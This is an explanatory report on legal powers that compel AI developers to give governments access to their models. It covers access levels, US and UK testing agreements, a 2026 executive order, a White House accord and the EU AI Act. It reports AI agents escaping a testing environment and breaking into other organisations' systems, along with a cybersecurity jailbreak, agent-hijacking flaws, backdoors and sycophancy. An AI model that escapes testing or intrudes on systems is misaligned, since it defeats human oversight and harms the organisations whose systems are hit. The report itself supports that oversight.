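# Legal powers to compel AI developers to give governments access to their models

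## What counts as access to a model, and what makes it compulsory

An advanced AI model is a computer program that gets most of its abilities from training on very large amounts of data, not from instructions that programmers wrote line by line, so its developers have to test it to find out what it can do. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their most capable models on their own servers and sell access to them. A government that wants to know whether such a model could help someone build a biological weapon therefore depends on the developer for any access beyond what a paying customer gets. Most government testing so far has relied on voluntary agreements, but a government can also use a law that requires the developer to provide access.

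Model access is the ability to run, inspect or modify a model, as distinct from receiving documents about it. How much a government learns depends on how deep the access goes and which version of the model the developer makes available.

### What a developer holds

The central asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. The developer also holds the source code, the training data, records of how it selected that data, and the results of its own tests.

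Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training a model to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards sit outside the weights, such as classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs) and system prompts (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's words). For testing, developers may also keep a "helpful-only" version without the refusal training, but this version does not always exist. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, in which case somebody has to build the helpful-only version separately. Until then, a legal demand limited to what the developer already has would not cover it.

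A developer can release the same weights as more than one product. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is on general sale, with added safeguards that block risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. If an official asks for access to "the model", it is unclear whether the developer should open Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 or one of the helpful-only snapshots behind them.

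### From a public interface to the weights

Most customers use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets them send inputs and receive outputs without holding the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses terms from software testing to describe levels of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator see only inputs and outputs. White-box access lets an evaluator see everything inside the model, including the weights, the activations (the signals that pass through the network as it works) and the gradients (which indicate how small changes would alter the output). It also lets the evaluator retrain the model. Grey-box access falls between the two. The paper adds a further category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

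A "de facto" white-box arrangement gives evaluators deep access without requiring the developer to hand over the model. Evaluators run whatever internal analysis they like through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) refined the scheme for tests of dangerous abilities. The description below draws on both accounts.

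| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API, after release | Send inputs and read outputs as a customer | How the released product behaves | What the model can do without its safeguards; anything before release |
| Black-box, before release | The same, sometimes with the model's written reasoning and with refusals or filters switched off | Dangerous abilities that the testers manage to draw out | Failures that the testers did not think to look for |
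| Grey-box | See some internals, such as the probability of each next word | Firmer estimates from fewer attempts | Most of the internal computation |
| White-box | Inspect and change anything inside | Hidden behaviour, and some evidence that a behaviour is absent | How the developer came to build the model as it did |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, data, records and internal results | Where a problem came from; whether the developer's claims match its records | How the model behaves under new tests |

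The line between grey-box and white-box access is not settled. Charnock and colleagues count retraining a model on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues list such fine-tuning among the white-box techniques. They agree that the main weakness of testing from outside is the huge number of possible inputs. An evaluator can find failures this way but cannot show that none exist. Outside testing has also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

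Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user's views. A tester who sees only the model's outputs can only collect conversations and look for signs of it. With white-box access, the tester can check whether the model's internal signals differ between conservative and liberal users. If they do not, that is much better evidence that the model will not pander in this way.

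Altering a model can also expose weaknesses that nobody has yet found by prompting it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), researchers attacked methods meant to remove or suppress dangerous knowledge, both by crafting inputs and by changing the model's weights or activations. The success of some of the tampering attacks correlated with that of input attacks the researchers had held back, so tampering gave them some warning of attacks they had not yet tried.

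In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur argued that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. They favoured it because it carries less risk than deeper access, works with any model design, and records the behaviour people will encounter. They left open when an auditor needs deeper access.

Cen returned to that question with two other researchers in November 2026. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of the audited model each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The answer changed with the task:

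- When the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries and a larger auditing network did most of the work. Deeper access cut the error only slightly.
- When it had to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another, an auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no output did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Each further look inside helped, apart from the middle layer.
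- When it had to spot lies by four large language models, 100 transcripts with one internal layer visible gave a score of 0.92, against 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Further layers added almost nothing.

The lie detectors also performed poorly on new types of lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.67 on these, compared with 0.99 on the type they had trained on, and for some types deeper access made them perform worse. The first two experiments used tiny classifiers, so the figures do not carry over to commercial systems. The result on substituted answers is still directly relevant to compulsion, because a government that has to compel access has more reason than an invited tester to wonder whether it is seeing the model's real responses.

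According to Charnock and colleagues, as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on any closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps private.

### A worked example: dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help a person with basic scientific training obtain and grow a dangerous virus, and tests it with a hundred hard virology questions. Through the public API, the model refuses ninety-five and answers five. This result is nearly worthless as a measure of the model's knowledge, because a model that knows nothing and a model that knows everything but refuses could both produce it. The result does show that the safeguards held against these questions in this wording, but not that they would hold against a user who rephrases the questions or looks for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards.

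The evaluator now asks a helpful-only version the same hundred questions. Most of the refusals disappear, so the score better reflects what the model knows. If the model outscores trained virologists, the evaluator has learned that only the safeguards keep users from getting that knowledge, and that anyone who stole the weights and removed the refusals would have it.

Anthropic met this problem with Mythos 5.1. Refusals were lowering the model's scores on automated tests on known biological weapons, so the company took several of the scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. On one of those tests, a set of multiple-choice virology questions with images, Anthropic reported a score of 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. The helpful-only snapshot also occasionally refused or underperformed, though the company judged that this made no significant difference. Such scores are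 lower bounds, since better prompting might raise them. They also don't show how useful the model would be in a laboratory. Biology experts who worked with the model gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and reviewers found guessed figures and order-of-magnitude scaling errors.

Bowen and colleagues argue for reading the two tests together because they answer different questions. If the helpful-only version lacks the dangerous ability and the public version refuses, the risk is probably low. Anthropic reported roughly this result for Claude Opus 5 and automated influence campaigns. If the model lacks the ability and the public version complies, it may be safe to release, but its safeguards would be inadequate for a stronger successor. If the model has the ability and the public version firmly refuses, the developer can justify releasing it through a monitored API but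 not publishing the weights. If the model has the ability and the public version refuses only weakly, the developer should not release it in any form until it has fixed the safeguards.

An evaluator who can test a model only with its safeguards on can also misjudge whether it is more capable than the previous one. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of its cybersecurity tests when both ran without safeguards, but about equal when both ran with them.

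Bowen and colleagues studied four commercial models from 2024 without access to helpful-only versions, which lack the usual safeguards. They estimated the models' knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough to avoid refusal. To measure refusal, they rewrote the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and the other three models with 10 to 15 per cent. This method works only where someone can write questions that test dangerous knowledge without sounding dangerous. They recommended that the law require companies to give safety agencies the helpful-only versions. In the United States, developers frequently supply these by agreement to the testing centre housed at NIST, the federal standards institute (NIST 2026).

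### Information, access and control over release

Legislators can give officials three kinds of access, and the word "access" often refers to more than one of them at once. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for audits based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", which includes documents as well as models.

An information power is a legal power to demand documents, data or answers. The 2023 US executive order that required certain developers to share test results with the federal government is an example. Under it, officials would read the results the company had obtained with its own methods, on the version it had chosen to test. An access power is a legal power to demand to use or inspect the model itself, so that officials can run their own tests. Control over release is a power to forbid, delay or set conditions on a model's entry to the market, or to order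 its withdrawal.

The powers to access a model, control its release and demand documents about it do not imply one another. Officials with an access power may discover a serious danger and have no authority to stop the release. Officials who control release may not need a separate access power, because they can refuse to approve a model they have not tested, but this does not work for a model the developer uses only inside the company. Documents help evaluators decide where to look, but they cannot replace access to the model. Charnock and colleagues note that a backdoor is very hard to detect from outside, even for evaluators who hold the full training data.

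An inquiry in the summer of 2026 shows the difference in practice. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues recount that three researchers from METR, an independent evaluation group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers worked through seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

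Access is voluntary when the developer may lawfully refuse or withdraw it, subject to any contract, and compulsory when the law attaches a consequence to refusal. Compulsory access is not necessarily deeper than voluntary access. A developer may volunteer a version without safeguards, while a statute may entitle officials to little more than an API. Developers have reasons to keep voluntary access shallow, however. Google, lobbying over the draft EU AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

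### Seven questions to ask of any power

1. Who holds it? The holder may be a regulator, a minister, a security agency or a court. Few public bodies employ people who can analyse a model's internals, so it matters whether the holder may appoint outside experts.

2. What triggers it? A power may apply to every model above a certain size, or only after an incident or on a suspicion. Definitions can defeat it. California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, Goyal and colleagues note, because its "critical safety incidents" turn on death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

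3. What must the developer hand over? The answer should settle the depth of access and the version of the model. Goyal and colleagues would add the number of queries and the computing power, since for some tests these can make up for shallower access.

4. By when? The code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance with the EU AI Act treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, according to Charnock and colleagues, who say that testers with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods. A long window has its own cost, because the developer may change the model before release.

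5. How does the law protect secrets? Even the probabilities that a model assigns to its next word can reveal details of its design. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, secure rooms on its premises and binding confidentiality duties. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities.

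6. What does refusal cost? The sanction may be a fine, a court order or exclusion from a market. A developer will weigh it against what it expects to lose by complying, including any delay to a release.

7. Who reviews it? A developer may object that a particular request would let somebody reconstruct its model, and Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for adjudicating such complaints. If the developer need not comply while the dispute runs, evaluators may not see the model until after its release.

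## Access by agreement in the United States and Britain

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain do most of the official testing of advanced AI models. CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, and UK AISI is part of the government department for science and technology. Neither can order a developer to give it access to a model, and both rely on agreements with the companies that grew out of public promises made in 2023.

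### From Bletchley to the present agreements

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A group of governments, including Britain and the United States, agreed there with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that states should help test the next generation of models before and after release. The agreement was a political statement that did not specify which version of a model a company should supply or how long testers should have it, and it set no penalty for refusing. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to do the testing, which then had to negotiate with one company at a time.

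The American institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. By the end of that year the two institutes had jointly tested pre-release versions of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and had published reports on both.

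In 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. Such memoranda record what the two sides intend to do and are not normally legally binding.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a day after reports that the administration was considering government clearance of new models before release (Axios, 2026, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Trump administration priorities (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*). Five American developers then had agreements, but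 Meta did not. In June the White House urged Meta to submit its models too, and *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported hopes of an early signature.

### How a voluntary test runs

An agreement with CAISI covers a continuing relationship rather than a single model, and allows for testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. The summary in NIST's announcement of the May agreements includes no minimum testing period, required depth of access or consequence for a company that withholds a model. NIST presented the loose drafting as a way for both sides to respond quickly as AI changes.

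The developer then supplies a version of the model. CAISI often receives one with safeguards reduced or removed, but the published summary does not entitle it to such a version.

The time evaluators have to test a model depends on when the developer hands it over and when it plans to launch. If a company finishes training late but keeps its launch date, evaluators have less time. Those who have built their tests in advance can still run them in a few days, but they have little time to follow up on a surprising result.

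Staff from several parts of the US government may take part in the tests. Evaluators regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from different agencies that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters in fields such as nuclear weapons, where realistic questions would contain secrets that officials could not safely send to an ordinary commercial server.

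The testers then tell the developer what they found. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It had also given UK AISI non-public material, including helpful-only versions of its models, to test its safeguards against biological misuse, and UK AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. These arrangements did not oblige OpenAI to act on the findings, and NIST describes their aim as "voluntary product improvements".

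Publication is the last and least dependable step. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, but it did not list the models, the versions or the time spent on each. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by Broadband Breakfast. Members of Congress began asking in August why its public reports on AI systems had suddenly ended. Without those reports, outsiders have to rely on a developer's own account of what the government tested and found.

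### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns cybersecurity, but section 3 deals with access to models. That section gave the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to complete two tasks. War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

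They had to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consultative role in setting up the scheme.

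They also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The trusted partners are organisations that receive a model early so they can strengthen their defences before attackers have it. The order mentions critical infrastructure, and separately directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

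Under the order's wording, the 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to its first partners, which may be some time before public release, although press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials two days would still be within the terms. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, as Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Even so, the full 30 days would be longer than many outside testers have had.

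The scheme is narrower than CAISI's agreements. Designation depends only on a model's cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer skipped the process for a model that should have gone through it.

Under the final part of Section 3, officials may not read the section as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration therefore cannot use the order to make access a condition of release, though Congress could still pass such a requirement. The order's general provisions preserve agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer worried that officials might leak its secrets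 would need protection from the framework's confidentiality terms, a separate contract or other law.

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete and had met its deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* (Semafor) reported the next day that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both accounts can be right if the companies had seen a draft but not the finished text. Semafor also reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way.

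*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington on 4 August to review the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share a document with everybody just because it was unclassified.

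On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. The signatories of ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions. Their main practical complaint was that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers and those who publish their models, and might let the large companies shape the rules in their own favour. They also wanted Congress to see it before writing any law on the subject. The next day, CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not released it.

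### Three releases in the summer of 2026

While officials were writing the framework, the government was already reviewing models, and three releases show how voluntary the arrangement was in practice.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, alongside Claude Mythos 5, a version for trusted organisations with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted both models through export controls because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity, as the AI Safety Newsletter recounted in *AISN #76*. The controls in effect took the models off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic on security. About two weeks after the suspension they allowed it to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI was in force throughout but did not protect the company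 from a sudden order.

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on the day the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 again. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch to about 20 government-approved organisations, which it did not name. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI called the limit temporary and said it did not want government-controlled access to become the norm. The general release followed about two weeks later, on 9 July, after what Forlini describes as close work with the government.

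Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Of the three cases, only this one resembles the sequence in the June order, because officials had early access and no restriction on the launch was reported. Forlini does not say how many days officials had the model or whether Google had switched off its safeguards. The same details are missing for the review of GPT-5.6, so it is hard to judge from outside whether either test could have found much.

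OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request, but it came two weeks after officials had forced a competitor to suspend two products, and OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. Although the agreement was voluntary in form, the government's other powers probably helped bring it about.

### The September pledges and the White House Accord

AI companies offered outsiders closer access in September 2026, after several had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting third-party evaluators working inside it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Embedded evaluators would see a model during development, so they might no longer have only a few days to examine it before launch. Sanger (2026) reported in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era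 model* that they would be able to blow the whistle if something went wrong, and that the idea came from the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors at nuclear sites.

The comparison with nuclear inspectors overstates the strength of the pledge. Governments accept those inspectors under treaties, whereas the companies made a public promise that they can withdraw unless they put it into a contract. The promise covers private evaluators and gives no government access to a model.

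On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The Accord has four layers of controls and audits, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces their wording. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed the first dates, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA.

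| Layer | What each company promised in September | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
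| Outside auditor or evaluator | Work with one that independently assesses the controls | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

None of the four layers gives the government access to a model. The auditor examines whether a company's controls work and reports to a committee of that company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who check different things. Meta's signature does not commit it to letting CAISI test anything.

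*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories said they were committed "regardless of whether this is required" and that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Trump said that the companies were "really going to be policing each other". The published milestones have dates, which make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments, but there is no penalty for missing them.

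Sanger lists embedded experts among the Accord's commitments and considers them its only advance on the voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained in July 2023. But the published text requires only an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who need not work inside the company. On that reading, only the companies that have separately promised embedded evaluators are committed to having them.

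Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew promises would not be enough. It followed them with an executive order, which Trump later revoked. Buchanan argued that AI's progress since then makes government action more necessary. He has consulted for Anthropic and other companies, but the order of events he described is publicly documented.

### Where agreement fails

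The most basic weakness of these agreements is that developers can refuse to sign. When the White House wanted access to Meta's models in June 2026, it could press the company in public but had no law requiring testing. Governments may never invite smaller or foreign developers to sign, and an agreement with the five best-known American companies does not cover them.

Signing a general commitment has not guaranteed timely access. In April 2024, five months after Bletchley, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given the British institute access to their models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The logistics are difficult because a company needs a stable version of the model, a secure way to share it and staff to answer questions, all in the busiest weeks before a launch.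 These difficulties are also reasons to set the terms in advance, which the Bletchley statement had not done.

Disagreement can arise even over whether a company has kept its promise. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking international safety commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked the model. Nobody had the authority to rule on whether a company had met the commitments, so the dispute could not be settled.

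Tests done by agreement can also be narrow. The developer may withhold the helpful-only version, limit the number of queries or deny access to the model's internals, and the institute must accept those limits or forgo the test. An institute that complains publicly risks losing access to the next model, so it has a reason to accept poor terms quietly. The public cannot easily tell a thorough test from a token one.

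Officials have no remedy designed for a developer that refuses access outright. The Fable 5 episode shows that they may use export controls instead. These gave the government great leverage over Anthropic, but they restrict who may receive a model and do not entitle an evaluator to run it. They also burdened every customer. A government with only this kind of power has to choose between tolerating a refusal and disrupting a product it has not been able to examine.

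The testing body can also be the weak party. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director. By November the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political staff could soften its findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

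Voluntary agreements can still be a good way to get deep access quickly. Developers have given CAISI and UK AISI versions of their models without safeguards, which no customer can use, and have fixed flaws within days of hearing about them. A company that trusts its testers will also volunteer information they did not know to ask for, which a reluctant company answering a legal demand is unlikely to do. Agreements work best when both sides want the test, and they give officials the least when a developer has something to hide or will not delay a launch, which is when a government most needs to see the model. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would make testing mandatory. European officials have also had to negotiate over access to Mythos 5, but they had the legal backing of the AI Act.

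## When the European Commission may demand access

The EU AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission demand information from AI developers under Article 91 and access to their models under Article 92. The Commission, the EU's executive body, uses these powers through its AI Office. The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. National regulators can ask the AI Office to request information on their behalf.

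Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change when the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor site. The Commission publishes a consolidated version of the amended Act online, dated 27 July 2026.

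### Which models the powers cover

The Act's duties fall on the "provider", the company or person that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The duties apply wherever the provider is based, but most providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who may have to answer the Commission's requests. A company can place a model on the market by selling access through an API, publishing the weights for download or building the model into a chatbot that people in the EU can use.

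The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) roughly define a general-purpose model as one that was trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition, however much computation was used to train it.

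Providers of some general-purpose models have extra duties because the models pose "systemic risk". The Act classes a model this way if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that they do once training has used more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

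A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the group, but it has to prove this, and its extra duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe. A provider has a better chance if it can show that its model lags behind the leading models, because the standard rises as they improve. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific advisers.

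Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, get only a partial exemption. If the licence is free and open, Article 53 excuses the provider from keeping technical documentation for officials and from supplying documentation to companies that build on the model. A licence that bars commercial use, or requires large companies to pay, does not qualify. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Models with systemic risk get no exemption. Officials can download an open model's weights like anyone else, so a compulsory demand would mainly get them unpublished material, such as source code or internal versions.

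A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original has systemic risk and the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation went into it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines apply this deadline to the model's whole "lifecycle", which starts with the main pre-training run and includes everything the provider later develops from it. An upgrade released in 2026 could therefore have the later deadline if the provider built it from one of these models, but a model from a new pre-training run would not.

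### Documents, dialogue and formal requests

The Commission's first source of information is the technical documentation that providers must already keep. Article 53 requires them to record how they trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and the AI Office can ask to see these records. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four further duties under Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

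Providers send some of this material without a formal demand. They have also met the AI Office for "technical compliance dialogues", informal discussions of how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

The Commission's first formal step is to request information. Under Article 91, it may ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or for any other information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider must supply and by when, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they say.

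The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request. It may also hold one before an access decision, which is the Commission's formal demand that a provider open its model for evaluation. That dialogue can cover the company's internal tests, safeguards and procedures, so officials may learn from it which version of the model they need.

Outside experts can also start an inquiry. The Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel can ask the Commission to send a company a request for information when it needs the answer for its work, but it cannot give companies orders itself. Under Article 90, it can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete,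 identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts.

After an alert, the Commission may use its powers once it has informed the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states. To conduct an evaluation, it must consult the Board. Article 92 does not require the Board's consent, so a member state trying to protect a national company could object but not use the Board to block the evaluation.

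### The two grounds for an evaluation

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model on either of two grounds:

- Compliance: "to assess compliance of the provider with obligations under this Regulation", but only "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient".
- Systemic risk: to investigate "systemic risks at Union level" that come from a model in the systemic-risk group, in particular after a qualified alert that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk.

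On either ground, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and may demand access to it through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. The Act calls this demand a "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The compliance ground applies to every general-purpose model whose provider has duties under the Act, including smaller models. The systemic-risk ground applies only to the most advanced models, but under it the Commission does not need to suspect that the provider has broken a rule. A company that meets all its duties could still have to give the Commission access to its model because officials are worried about a new kind of cyberattack.

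| Model | Provider's duties | Compliance ground | Systemic-risk ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, no systemic risk | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | Available | Not available |
| Free and open licence, no systemic risk | Copyright policy and training-data summary | Available, but with fewer duties to check | Not available |
| Systemic risk, open or closed | All of Articles 53 and 55 | Available | Available |
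| On the market before 2 August 2025 | Same as for newer models, but by 2 August 2027 | Little to enforce before that date | Unclear before that date if the model has systemic risk |

The last row is uncertain because of the wording of the transitional rule, which gives providers of older models until August 2027 to comply with "the obligations laid down in this Regulation". A provider could argue that these obligations include the duty to give the Commission access to its model. The Commission could reply that its power to investigate a danger does not depend on whether the provider's other duties have begun.

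### Going straight to an evaluation

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's powers as designed to escalate, from requesting information to evaluating the model to demanding corrective measures. This is accurate for the compliance ground, which requires the Commission to have gathered information under Article 91 and found it insufficient. What a company says in an informal dialogue does not appear to count, because the company did not supply it under that article. Even after a year of meetings, officials would probably need to send a formal request before relying on this ground. A company cannot avoid an evaluation by ignoring the request, since an empty reply is also insufficient.

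The systemic-risk ground contains no such condition, so the Commission may go straight to an evaluation. It also does not have to wait for an alert from the scientific panel. Christoph describes this ground as arising when the panel issues an alert, but the words "in particular" in Article 92 mean that an alert is only the leading example. Article 92 itself requires only that the Commission consult the Board first.

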